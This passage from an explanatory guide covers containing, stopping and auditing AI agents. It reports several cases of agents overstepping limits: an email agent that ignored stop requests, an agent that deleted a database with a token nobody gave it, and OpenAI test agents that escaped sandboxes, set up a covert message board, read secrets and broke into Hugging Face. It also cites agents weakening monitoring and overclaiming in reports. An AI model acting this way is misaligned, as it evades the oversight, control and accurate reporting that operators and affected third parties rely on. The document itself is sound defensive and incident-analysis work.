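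Google's experience with App Engine, a service that runs other people's programs, supports using several barriers together. Its engineers replaced functions that directly accessed the network and files with safer versions. They compiled Python programs into a restricted form, then added an outer layer that shut a program down if it made an unexpected request to the operating system. Over the next five years, the team caught a few people exploiting flaws in the inner layers, all of them security researchers, and the remaining layers contained every attack. This is Google's assessment of its own system, and the few known cases don't rule out undetected ones.

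Containers and virtual machines don't control what an agent does over the network. The OpenAI models that compromised third parties' systems in July 2026 must have had some route to those systems. A list of approved addresses closes most routes. But an agent that deploys software on Railway needs Railway's address on its list, and a filter that checks only addresses can't tell a domain change from a deletion. Telling them apart requires a program that reads each request.

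Almost every sandbox also depends on outside services to supply software packages, collect logs, issue credentials, and start and stop the sandboxes. One copy of each service often handles hundreds of sandboxes and has wider access than any of them. If a service has a flaw, or passes on requests it should refuse, an agent can get around its own sandbox without breaking it, and a problem in one sandbox can spread to the others. At Google, each location has its own system for authorising jobs, and machines there accept jobs from no other. An operator of agents can do the same on a smaller scale by giving sandboxes that handle payments their own supporting services, with as few rights as possible.

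### Cells that fail separately

The whole workflow can be split up, as well as its supporting services. Google divides some systems into complete copies, which it calls failure domains, so that a failure in one leaves the others running. Engineers at Amazon describe a similar design in which each copy, called a cell, serves a fixed share of the customers.

The invoice company could divide its suppliers among four cells, each with its own agent, credentials and queue, and each processing 25 invoices an hour. A fault in one cell would then expose about 88 invoices instead of 350, and staff could freeze that cell for investigation while the other three kept running.

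This works if the fault stays in one cell. Hidden instructions in one supplier's invoice would affect only the cell that handles that supplier. But if all four agents use the same model and prompt, and the model tends to stop asking for approval after a few hours of routine work, all four will probably stop asking on the same night and the exposure is back to 350. Agent cells therefore need some deliberate differences. One cell could use another model, or start two hours before the rest, so that its problems show up first.

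Cells can also share a dependency that nobody has noticed. Railway ran customers' programs on its own machines, on Amazon's cloud and on Google's. On 19 May 2026, Google Cloud wrongly suspended Railway's account. Programs on the other two systems also became unreachable, because the servers that directed traffic to them got their routes from a service hosted at Google (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026, *Incident Report*). The servers used saved routes for a while, but once those expired they could no longer find the programs, which were still running. Google restored access to the account within minutes, but the disks, computers and network each needed separate recovery, and the outage lasted about eight hours.

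Railway had built its routing service to survive the loss of several machines, and had tested this in live use, but the whole service depended on one account. An organisation that runs agents in separate cells should check whether the cells all depend on the same model supplier, login system or credential issuer. A cell that keeps saved copies of data from a shared service can look independent until those copies expire.

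### Delayed deletion and separate backups

Some bad actions will get past all the limits described so far, and recovery then depends on whether the data still exists. With delayed deletion, or soft deletion, a service hides data at once but destroys it only after a waiting period. Railway already had a 48-hour delay for volumes that people deleted through its website, but not for volumes deleted through its API. In *Postgress volume lost*, the Railway customer antjanlaban (2026) described deleting the wrong production volume on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, with the same API request. The customer did not mention an AI agent. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and did not mention disaster backups.

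After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and also delayed the deletion of backups. The delay needs to cover every way of deleting data. Google's *Data Integrity* reports that the worst sudden losses came from developers working on deletion code in a system they didn't know well. It therefore advises building the delay into the storage service, where new code can't easily bypass it. This advice applies even more to agents, because an agent is nearly always new to the system it is working on. The agent's credentials must also not allow it to shorten the delay.

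Railway's 48-hour delay is short. A volume deleted on a Friday afternoon would be gone for good by Sunday afternoon, before most offices reopen. Google describes delays of 15 to 60 days as common and sees little reason to go beyond 60, since people report most problems by then. Longer delays use more storage and can conflict with promises to erase people's data.

The delay also covers only what the service treats as a deletion. In May, muckenhammer-create (2026) reported in *Production Data Loss* accidentally replacing a production volume. According to the reply, the 48-hour delay applied to deleted volumes but apparently not to wiped ones. In *Volume data loss*, another thread on Railway's forum, the volume was intact but the tables inside it were empty. Delaying the deletion of a volume doesn't protect against an agent's mistake inside the database. Keeping old versions of files has a similar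 gap. Google found it useful against corrupted data but not against most accidental deletions, because some systems discard the old versions along with the file.

Those cases need a backup rather than a replica, which is a second live copy that follows every change, including deletions. Railway's database guide, *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, still warns that wiping a volume deletes its backups and that only copies exported elsewhere survive the deletion of a volume or project. Crane quoted the first warning the day after the deletion and complained that it was buried in Railway's documentation. Calling the copies backups also made it easy to assume they would survive.

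The guide suggests sending an exported copy each night to a separate storage area, either at Railway or with another provider. For a workflow with agents, another provider is much safer, because an account-wide token like the one at PocketOS would presumably reach storage in the same account. The agent's machine should hold no credential for that provider, and the job that makes the copies should be able to add new ones but not delete old ones. Old copies are worth keeping for months, because people are likely to discover an agent's small mistakes long after they begin. Google reviewed 19 of its own data recoveries and found that the hardest involved slow damage that people discovered weeks or months after it began.

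A backup of this kind saved the Australian pension fund UniSuper in 2024, though no AI agent was involved. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024), Google Cloud deleted the fund's systems, and copies in other Google regions didn't help. Without a backup at another company, the fund would have lost everything it stored on Google Cloud.

The Swedish broadcaster TV4 lost the finished second series of *The Challenge Sverige*. A newspaper reported in October 2026 that an AI agent had deleted it, but Priestley (2026) writes in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that TV4's investigation found human error and no AI involvement. The backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, so editors are recutting the series, which will air in 2027 instead of November.

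## Stopping the run

The invoice company's staff probably spent most of the half hour between the alert at 02:00 and the stop at 02:30 checking whether the alert was real. They could have paused the agent immediately and investigated afterwards. That would have wasted some time if the alert had been false, so the designer has to decide how likely an alert must be to be real to justify a pause.

### When to pause

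Let p be the chance that the alert is true. Let L be the loss if it is true and the agent keeps working during the investigation, and let K be the cost of pausing an agent that turns out to be fine. Leaving the agent alone costs p × L on average. Pausing it costs (1 − p) × K on average, because the pause is needless only if the alert is false. The staff should therefore pause when

p × L > (1 − p) × K

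which is the same as p > K / (K + L).

Suppose the company estimates L at €9,000, mostly for urgent payments that would leave the bank during the investigation, and K at €600, for staff time and invoices that miss the morning payments. The threshold is then 600 / 9,600, or 6.25%, so the company gains by pausing if more than one alert in 16 is true.

A decent monitor can pass that test even when most of its alerts are false. Suppose the agent misbehaves one night in 90, and the monitor catches 90% of the bad nights but also raises a false alert on 5% of the good ones. Over a year, it would raise about 18 false alerts and three or four true ones, so p is about 17%. The needless pauses would cost about €11,000 a year, and the justified ones would save about €33,000. But after five false alerts in a row, the staff will be tempted to ignore the next one, which is a good reason to set the rule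 in advance.

L and K are guesses, but a bad guess matters less than one might expect. If L is €3,000, the threshold rises to 16.7%, and pausing roughly breaks even. If L is €27,000, the threshold falls to 2.2%, and pausing is clearly right. L grows with the length of the investigation. K depends on the time of day, since a short pause at 02:00 delays very little, but one at 05:30 could make dozens of good invoices miss the bank run.

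Staff can sometimes avoid most of the loss by stopping only part of the run. They could hold only the urgent payments and let the rest of the night's work continue, but they would then have more suspect invoices to check if the alert were true. Pauses can also cause problems elsewhere. OpenAI traced a service disruption of about 30 minutes to an interaction between automated systems that allocate computing capacity, after a protective circuit breaker had paused some of their scheduling.

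The rule is easiest to misuse when the harm would fall on outsiders, because a company may leave their losses out of L. For an agent that could get into another organisation's systems, L is so large that almost any credible alert justifies a pause.

Some events call for the same calculation even without an alert. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, argues that a long-running agent creates new risks as it acquires new capabilities, and that someone should reassess each time whether the task should continue (Ramesh, 2026, *When the sandbox won't hold*). The agent at PocketOS acquired such a capability when it found the token that let it delete the database. A harness that paused whenever an agent tried to use a credential nobody had given it would have stopped the agent before it used the token.

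### Who decides, and what happens if nobody answers

The company should do this calculation beforehand, not at 02:00, and give the staff on duty a list of alerts for which they can pause the agent without asking anyone. The list can be broad, because a mistaken pause costs €600 and the run can continue afterwards. Approval to restart should be harder to get than permission to pause.

If nobody answers an alert, the safe default is for the harness to pause the run itself. For example, it could call one employee at 02:00 and another at 02:05, then pause at 02:10 unless somebody had cleared the alert. The agent would then process about 17 more invoices instead of 50. The timer has to run outside the agent's sandbox, and a failed phone call should count as no answer.

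*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends automatic circuit breakers, designed to be reset quickly, for accidental losses of control, such as when several systems interact too fast for people to follow. When an AI system is deliberately working against its operators, it recommends a planned series of escalating measures that people authorise one by one. The paper is about catastrophes, but the same choice comes up in smaller incidents. At 02:00 the staff can't tell which situation they are in, so it makes sense to automate the first pause and leave later measures, such as cutting off a whole network, to people. The reset shouldn't be automatic, though, because a misbehaving agent would then carry on.

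### Pausing, draining and killing

An operator can stop an agent in three ways. Pausing freezes the run between steps and preserves its context and sandbox. Draining lets the agent finish its current unit of work and then stops it. Killing ends the agent's programs immediately.

| Method | Effect on the invoice agent | When it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | It starts no new step, though an invoice may be half entered | Credentials and connections expire during a long pause, or actions already under way continue |
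| Drain | It finishes the current invoice, which takes about 36 seconds | The agent is misbehaving, or the unit of work is long |
| Kill | It stops in the middle of whatever it is doing | A request is in progress, or the harness hasn't saved the context |

Pausing is usually the best response to an alert that nobody has confirmed yet. If the alert is false, the run can resume where it stopped, and if it is true, the context is still there to examine.

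Draining suits planned stops, such as a software update or a supplier's scheduled withdrawal of a model. It leaves no invoice half-finished. But a misbehaving agent would use those 36 seconds to approve and pay one more invoice, and an agent moving a large set of files might need hours to finish its unit. A drain therefore needs a deadline, after which the harness pauses or kills the run.

Killing a run is right when its next action could do serious harm, for instance when an agent is deleting data or gaining access it shouldn't have. However, it leaves uncertain whether any request still in progress, such as a payment order, went through. Programs that the main program started may also keep running after it is killed. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes ending the whole process group, meaning the program and everything it launched, as the clean option, although partial work is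 lost. It also describes a case in which an operator kills a run just after it has locked a piece of work to keep other runs away, but before it has set up its clean-up code. The command it launched keeps running, and the lock stays in place.

### Why the agent can't be in charge of its own stop

All three methods have to work on an agent that doesn't cooperate. In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions as chat messages. In Yue's account, which Willison reproduces, this workflow had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the harness had to compact the context, replacing older material with a shorter version, and her instruction to wait was lost.

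The agent began deleting emails in bulk. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked it from her phone what it was doing, and at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 she told it to stop. It kept going, and she had to run to the computer to stop it. According to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), it deleted hundreds of emails.

From her phone, she could only ask the agent to stop, and that request was no stronger than the instruction the agent had already lost. It hardly matters whether her messages were waiting in a queue or the model read them and continued.

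Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, measured how often such requests work. He gave agents a routine server check that took several commands, and after the first or second command he told them to halt. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, stopped in none of 40 runs and issued about 2.5 more commands on average. They never mentioned the halt notice when it appeared in a command's output, and when it appeared as a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it all 20 times but finished the task anyway. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped 80% of the time.

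These are old models and the task was harmless, so current models may well obey more often. Still, a stop button that fails one time in five would be unacceptable. When Munirathinam instead had the harness end the loop as soon as the halt notice appeared, all 120 runs across six models stopped. Every action goes through the harness, so this result is close to guaranteed, and the stop belongs there for that reason.

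*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates safety tests for agents, lists the same failure among its examples, with an agent that acknowledges a pause but keeps calling tools. Agents can also interfere with the systems that would trigger a stop. By October 2026, OpenAI had described two cases of agents weakening its safety monitoring. An agent must not be able to tamper with either the stop control or the monitor.

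Sending the agent a request can still be useful after the harness has cut off its tools. The staff could ask the invoice agent which invoice it was working on and what it had left unfinished. They would have to check the answer, but it might save them some searching.

### When the harness's own stop leaks

Putting the stop in the harness helps only if the harness actually stops the agent's actions. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks with small programs that involved no model. It checked what most operators would assume: that no action takes effect while a run is waiting for approval, that a rejected action never happens, that resuming a run doesn't repeat an action, and that nothing more happens after a cancellation or timeout. None of the six met this standard.

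Five of the frameworks can pause for approval before an action, but all five let a parallel action go ahead during the pause. If the invoice agent asks a manager to approve an invoice and emails the supplier in the same step, the framework holds the invoice but sends the email before the manager can refuse. Khan also found that some tools finished their work in the background after a run was cancelled, and that some actions took effect after a framework had reported a timeout.

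How often this matters depends on whether the model issues such actions in parallel. In 1,200 runs with live models on tasks designed to measure this, 215 leaked an action. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, and the gap did not appear. Relying on this would be unwise, because Khan could reliably get models to act in parallel by planting instructions in material the agent read.

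His remedy, SoundGate, is a separate program that must allow each effect before it happens. It holds effects during a pause, drops the ones a person rejects, and blocks any further effects from a cancelled run. It blocked every violation he had measured and added about a millisecond per change. Like Atomix, it works only if the agent has no other way to affect the outside world.

### The order of steps

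A stop has to reach the agent, everything the agent has started, and the effects already on their way out. A sensible order is:

1. **Block new work.** Close the invoice queue and prevent the harness from starting another tool or sending another request to the model. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* points out that a harness that checks for a stop only once per step can let a tool slip through, so it should check before every tool call and model request. Any service that automatically restarts crashed programs has to leave this one alone.
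2. **Revoke credentials.** Anything the first step missed will then fail when it tries to reach the ledger or the bank. Some services accept a credential until it expires without checking whether anyone has revoked it, and there the staff have to block the agent's account as well. They need credentials of their own for the clean-up.
3. **Stop sub-agents and queued jobs.** These include helpers the agent has launched and tasks it has scheduled for later. The harness should also withdraw open approval requests, or a manager who reads one at 07:00 could approve a payment for a run that ended hours ago.
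4. **Hold outgoing effects.** For the invoice company, these are any unsent emails and the 338 suspect payments waiting for 06:00. Holding them is better than cancelling them, because most are fine.
5. **Preserve logs and memory.** Copy the agent's context, its files and the harness's log before any clean-up script deletes them.

Copying evidence comes last because it can take minutes, during which an agent that hasn't been stopped could keep working. The earlier steps therefore mustn't destroy any evidence. The harness should save the log and context outside the sandbox throughout the run, and the stop command should switch off automatic clean-up. If the context exists only in a running program's memory, the staff should pause the program and copy its memory before killing it.

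The clock can change the order. At 05:55, with five minutes left before the bank run, holding the payments comes first.

One command should carry out all five steps and report which ones succeeded. A tired employee working from a document would probably forget the approval requests, and a command that reported only "stopped" could hide a failure to revoke a credential. Giving each run its own credential helps because staff can revoke it without interrupting other work and trace alerts about it to that run.

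### OpenAI and Hugging Face, May to July 2026

OpenAI faced most of these decisions in the summer of 2026. It was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws, with many agents in separate sandboxes and some of its usual safeguards turned off. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages through Artifactory, an internally hosted service. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents used Artifactory to leave messages for each other and to reach the internet.

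On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and recognised that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary, and it continued. Under the stopping rule, the staff seem to have underestimated L. The responders had confirmed the behaviour, so p was no longer in doubt, and pausing would presumably have caused little disruption because OpenAI could have repeated the test later.

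By then, agents had administrator access to Artifactory, and they used the service so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. On 5 July, responders investigating the outage found an account and other changes that nobody had authorised. They took Artifactory offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Early on 6 July they started a rebuilt copy that blocked the weakness they had found, and on 7 July the cybersecurity tests resumed. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt service. That afternoon the agents set up a new message board.

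The stop on 5 July was careful, but the decision-makers lacked important information. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had seen some forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board in late May. The leaders responsible for the July response didn't know about the message board or grasp what communication between the agents meant. They therefore treated the problem as a flaw in Artifactory and repaired it, but the models still tended to look for such flaws. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before removing the threat restores the original situation, which here took about a day.

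*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical review of the company's report, calls the failure to pass on these warnings by far the biggest and most alarming failure of the incident. That seems fair, because two groups had seen the behaviour before the outage. An organisation can make such failures less likely by attaching every past alert to the workload that caused it, so that anyone considering a restart sees the full history.

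Between 10 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to look for ways to cheat on the test. A review by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, summarised in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 joined the attack. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to controlling several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

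Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer, unaware that its own agents were involved. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual account activity. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of a machine outside their sandboxes. By 20 July, OpenAI had blocked all new ExploitGym runs. That day it connected the activity to the Hugging Face break-in and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

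Part of the damage on 19 July came from agents running a different internal model. They found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to create new administrator credentials. Revoking the old credentials wouldn't have prevented this, because the agents could make new ones. After a stop like this, responders have to replace the keys that produce credentials and search shared storage for anything the stopped agents left behind.

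OpenAI then extended the stop from one test to the models themselves. By 23 July its teams had reported shutting down everything that used the main model's family, and on 25 July the company halted all training and use of that model and its derivatives. On 29 July its teams found one more saved version of a model from the family and shut it down. It had received little traffic, which may be why they missed it. Before an operator can say that a model has stopped, it needs a list of every place the model is running and a way to check that list against actual use.

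Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The agents got out in July through a weakness that responders hadn't yet found, so a short pause followed by the same repair would probably have led to the same result a week earlier. The pause would have had to last until somebody understood why the agents kept looking for a way out.

### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

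Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had since set a time limit for responding to worrying activity. The company's monitoring system, which reads models' written reasoning and actions, should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting such activity, and the most severe alerts trigger a call to someone at any hour. If the people called can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

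The best part of this rule is that staff who receive a severe alert must stop the run unless they have a good reason to let it continue, and "we don't know yet" isn't good enough. Before the rule, on 27 June, the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it.

A 30-minute limit starting at the alert would have required a pause by 12:33 on 19 July, about two hours before the agents are known to have read the stored secrets. However, responders linked that alert to ExploitGym only later, so they might not have known what to pause. OpenAI is developing tools that find and halt tests by workload, agent type or task, which should help.

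OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. That is plausible, but it refined its methods for spotting this behaviour after the incident, and the next problem may look different.

Thirty minutes is also long for some workflows. If both stages took their full time, the invoice agent would process another 100 invoices between detection and pause. The stopping rule is stricter because staff should pause the agent as soon as p is above the threshold and investigate afterwards. OpenAI's limit makes more sense when pausing is expensive, as it can be for a large training run. The invoice company could combine the two by pausing immediately on a severe alert and allowing 30 minutes to clear a milder one.

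### What EU law asks of a stop function

The EU's AI Act will make a working stop a legal requirement for some AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers of high-risk systems must enable the people overseeing them, as appropriate and proportionate, to intervene in a system's operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that makes it "come to a halt in a safe state". Those people must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output.

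Article 14 doesn't define a safe state or specify how fast the system must halt. A kill that leaves a payment in an unknown condition might not comply, nor might a pause that lets parallel actions continue. Merely sending the agent a message to stop, as in Yue's case, would be hard to defend.

The European Union postponed these requirements in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026. They now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, these systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. An agent that only processes supplier invoices probably isn't high-risk, but one that assesses people's credit could be.

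Systems on the market before the relevant date must meet the requirements only if their design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

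## Finding out what the agent did

The invoice company has stopped its agent and put the suspect payments on hold. The staff want to release the good ones in time for the 06:00 bank run, so they have three and a half hours to find out what the agent did. They have to compare their records with the actual state of every system the agent touched and settle the differences. Accountants call this reconciliation, and they do a simple version whenever they check a company's books against its bank statement.

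For an agent, the procedure has six steps:

1. **Fix a cut-off time.** Here it is 02:30. The bank and the mail server will keep changing after that, so the staff should note when they read each record. They should also make corrections with their own credentials, so that nobody mistakes these for the agent's work.
2. **List the intended actions.** This list has to come from material the agent couldn't edit, such as the original invoices, the company's payment rules and the managers' approval records.
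3. **List the recorded tool calls.** These come from the harness's log. They include calls by any helpers the agent launched, and calls that never got a response.
4. **Query each outside system for its actual state.** The staff should ask the bank for everything the agent's credential did that night, because a search limited to payments in the log would miss any that bypassed the harness.
5. **Match the three lists item by item.** The amounts and account numbers have to agree, too.
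6. **Settle every mismatch.** Each item ends up marked as correct, in need of repair, or unknown. Every unknown item gets a named person and a deadline.

Comparing only the log with the bank's records would miss the 28 wrongly approved invoices, because the agent requested those payments and the bank accepted them. The errors show up only when the payments are checked against the approval records. For agents that redo work after a failure, *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) recommends comparing the resulting state with the task, because a record of past calls can expose most duplicates but not a wrong change made for the first time. The paper didn't test this recommendation, but the invoice case shows why it makes sense.

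A payment that appears at the bank but not in the log is more alarming, because either the agent bypassed the harness or someone else used its credential.

### Why the agent's account is only a lead

Agents' reports leave out most of their actions, although asking for a report would be quicker than reading the log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared reports with logs for 5,115 sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. Much of this omission is unavoidable, because any useful report is shorter than the log. About a third of the claims concerned outcomes, such as "all tests pass", which are the hardest kind to confirm from an action log.

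Agents can also be wrong without hiding anything. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how agents handle failed requests. Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated an effect. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) attributes the problem to agents taking a real action and then claiming a broader outcome than the action establishes. For example, the invoice agent might correctly report that it sent 650 payment requests but wrongly conclude that it had paid 650 invoices.

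A summary may also contain second-hand claims. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) quotes Anthropic as acknowledging that its Opus 5 model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

The staff should still read the agent's account, because it may mention a workaround or a second tool they wouldn't have thought to check. But they shouldn't use it to settle a mismatch, and if the agent denies having touched a system, they should search that system anyway.

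### What a usable log contains

A good log lets someone reconstruct each action without trusting the model. Ezell and colleagues recommend recording the inputs and outputs of every component, since a filter or a piece of connecting code can also cause a failure. Each entry needs a time, identifiers for the session and the component, and the exact version of the model. For each tool call, they would record the tool's version, what the agent attempted, what the tool returned, any errors, and how the agent got access. They would also record the tool's state before, during and after the call, which is especially useful when an agent has overwritten something.

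The harness should write a log entry before it sends a request and another when the response arrives. If only the first entry exists, the outcome of the request is unknown. If the harness logs only the response, a crash before it arrives can leave a payment unrecorded.

In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) measured the value of these records by injecting faults into a small system for running agents' tool calls. When Xu removed the system's ledger of actions, all 170 effects in one test were orphaned, meaning they existed in the outside system but the agent's side had no record that they had completed. With the ledger restored but reconciliation switched off, the safeguards against duplicates worked, but all 100 crashes that came just after an effect stayed unresolved, with no way to tell what had happened.

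The full system handled only about a seventh as many actions per second as one with no safeguards. A live agent would probably slow down much less, because it spends much of its time waiting for the model, whereas Xu replayed recorded model responses. A bigger drawback is that the system doesn't mark an action complete without saved evidence. When Xu made evidence saving fail, 75 of 100 trials stayed unresolved. For payments, leaving them unresolved is still better than marking them complete without evidence.

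Xu's system also links log entries cryptographically, so that altering an old one breaks the chain. This doesn't protect against anyone who holds the key, so the agent must not have access to it.

How long to keep the log depends on how late people might discover a problem. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic's default in 2025 was 30 days. They suggest longer periods where incidents are more likely or more severe, for example when agents can make purchases or use people's accounts.

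### When a request times out

Suppose the bank's system slowed down at 21:40, and five of the agent's payment requests timed out. The bank may have created the payment orders or not, and the missing reply fits both. Trofimov and Novikov show that each obvious reaction can go wrong:

- If the agent sends the request again and the first one worked, the supplier gets paid twice. They call this a duplicated effect.
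- If the agent assumes success and the request had failed, the supplier doesn't get paid. This is a missing effect.
- If the agent issues a refund to be safe and the request had failed, the company creates a refund for a payment it never made. This is an orphaned compensation, and it is a mistake even when the guess turns out to be right, because nobody had evidence for it.

Checking whether a request went through before retrying it often prevents duplicates, but it can fail when the request is still on its way. Li ran 25,930 test episodes with nine models and six simulated services. When the request had gone through and only the reply was lost, the strongest models created a duplicate in 0.5% of episodes, because they checked first, while weaker models created one in 18%. When the original request was still on its way, the strongest models checked, found nothing, and retried, creating a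 duplicate in 56% of episodes. When the network delivered one request twice, the figure was 74%, and the agent saw only a normal success message.

Li proves that better models can't fully solve this problem. For example, the bank might never receive the agent's payment request one night, and on another night receive it but carry it out two hours later. During those two hours, every check finds no payment on either night, so the agent can't tell the two nights apart. An agent that retries within that time on the first night will also retry on the second and pay the supplier twice.

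Waiting works if the service guarantees a limit on delays. If the bank finishes or drops every request within ten minutes, and its list of orders is never more than two minutes behind, an order that is not on the list after 12 minutes doesn't exist. Li notes that few services publish such a limit. In tests with delays of 40 seconds to two hours, waiting even an hour did worse than attaching an idempotency key to every request.

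If a request carries an idempotency key, the service ignores a second copy, so the agent can retry safely whether or not the first request went through. When every service in Li's tests accepted keys, agents attached them 98% of the time, and the share of episodes with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In the episodes that still had duplicates, the agent had sent the first request without a key or changed the key when it retried.

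After a run is stopped, its replacement can easily retry a payment under a new key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) builds its key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a rounded time. That works for a retry a few seconds later. But a replacement agent at 03:00 has a different identity and time, so its key would be different and the bank would accept the second payment. It is safer for the harness to build the key from the invoice number and save it in the log. The staff also need to know how long the bank stores keys.

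Without a key, the outcome stays unknown until someone has proof. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) describes a design that marks a request "outcome unknown" when the reply is lost. A query by identifier can resolve this state, but a missing receipt doesn't count as proof of failure. *RetryBench* (2026) explains that a search that finds nothing can mean the action failed, is still pending, or succeeded but isn't visible yet. Automatic retries don't check which of these happened. In Li's tests, they cut the share of episodes in which every required action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%, so designers should switch them off for actions without keys.

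### What tools reveal about outcomes

The tool determines whether anyone can get that proof. Trofimov and Novikov show that if a tool is a black box, with no status lookup, no lasting receipt and no safe way to repeat a request, no procedure built around it can safely settle an unknown outcome. The participants in a database run a recovery protocol to reach agreement after a crash, but an outside service has no such protocol with its callers.

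They also surveyed the labels on 98,291 tools that 4,838 servers in the official MCP registry offered in July 2026. About a quarter of the tools had no labels, but a single publisher supplied 45% of the tools, all fully labelled, and 47% of the remaining tools had none. Only 12.9% of all tools had a meaningful label for whether they do something destructive, since that label doesn't apply to tools that only read data.

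Even complete labels wouldn't solve the problem, because MCP has no label for a status lookup or an idempotency key. A newer, experimental part of the standard can give the caller a handle for checking progress, but the reply containing the handle can get lost too. The survey covered only what tools declare, and some tools are probably safer than their labels suggest.

A designer therefore has to read each tool's documentation and run tests to find out how to look up an outcome using the company's own reference, and how long a new effect can take to show up. The inventory of actions should get two more columns for these answers.

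### Reconciling 650 invoices

In the invoice example, the harness's log contains 650 invoices, with 645 confirmed payment requests and the five that timed out at 21:40. The agent had attached no keys. It retried one of the five and moved on from the others. The staff query the three outside systems and get this result:

| Invoices | Number | Ledger entries | Payment orders at the bank | Emails sent | Finding |
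|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 23:00, payment confirmed | 295 | 295 | 295, of which 10 have left | 295 | Correct |
| Timed out, one order found | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Correct; only the reply was lost |
| Timed out and retried | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | One order too many |
| Timed out, no order found | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Unknown |
| After 23:00, approved or no approval needed | 322 | 322 | 322, of which 11 have left | 322 | Correct |
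| After 23:00, approval missing | 28 | 28 | 28, of which 1 has left | 28 | Wrongly approved |
| Total | 650 | 650 | 649, of which 22 have left | 650 | |

Comparing totals would have been misleading. There were 649 orders for 650 invoices, so the staff might have looked for one missing payment, when two were missing and one was duplicated. If only one had been missing and one duplicated, the totals would have matched and neither error would have shown.

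These three invoices come from the part of the night when nobody had reason to doubt the agent's work. The agent was still asking managers for approval at 21:40, but ordinary faults also happen while an agent is behaving properly, so the reconciliation has to cover the whole run.

A program can do this matching in minutes, which leaves 31 invoices for people. Staff need to phone the bank about the two unknown ones, because this bank leaves orders it is holding for fraud checks off its list. If the bank can't answer before 06:00, the staff should wait, because paying two suppliers a day late is usually cheaper than paying them twice and asking for the money back.

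### Amazon's outage and the stale check

The results of a reconciliation can go out of date while people are still acting on them. An October 2025 outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, began with an out-of-date check, though no AI agent was involved. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how automation broke the address records of DynamoDB, a database service that many other Amazon services depend on.

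One program wrote plans for which addresses the service should use, and three independent copies of a second program applied them. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, but then ran into unusual delays. Meanwhile, another copy applied a much newer plan. The slow copy then overwrote it with the old plan because its earlier check was out of date. The faster copy, which was by then cleaning up old plans, deleted the one that had just come back into use. This removed every address for the service's main entry point in that region.

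The deletion also left the records in an inconsistent state that blocked further updates, so the automation couldn't repair its own damage. The outage began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers found the cause by 12:38 a.m. and restored the records by 2:25 a.m.

Meanwhile, the program that manages the physical servers behind Amazon's virtual machines had lost its links to many of those servers. It had so many links to restore that new ones expired before it could finish. AWS had no established recovery procedure for this, and engineers tried several remedies before they limited incoming work and restarted selected machines. The links were back at 5:28 a.m., but virtual machine launches didn't fully return to normal until 1:50 p.m. AWS switched off the address automation worldwide until it had fixed the flaw.

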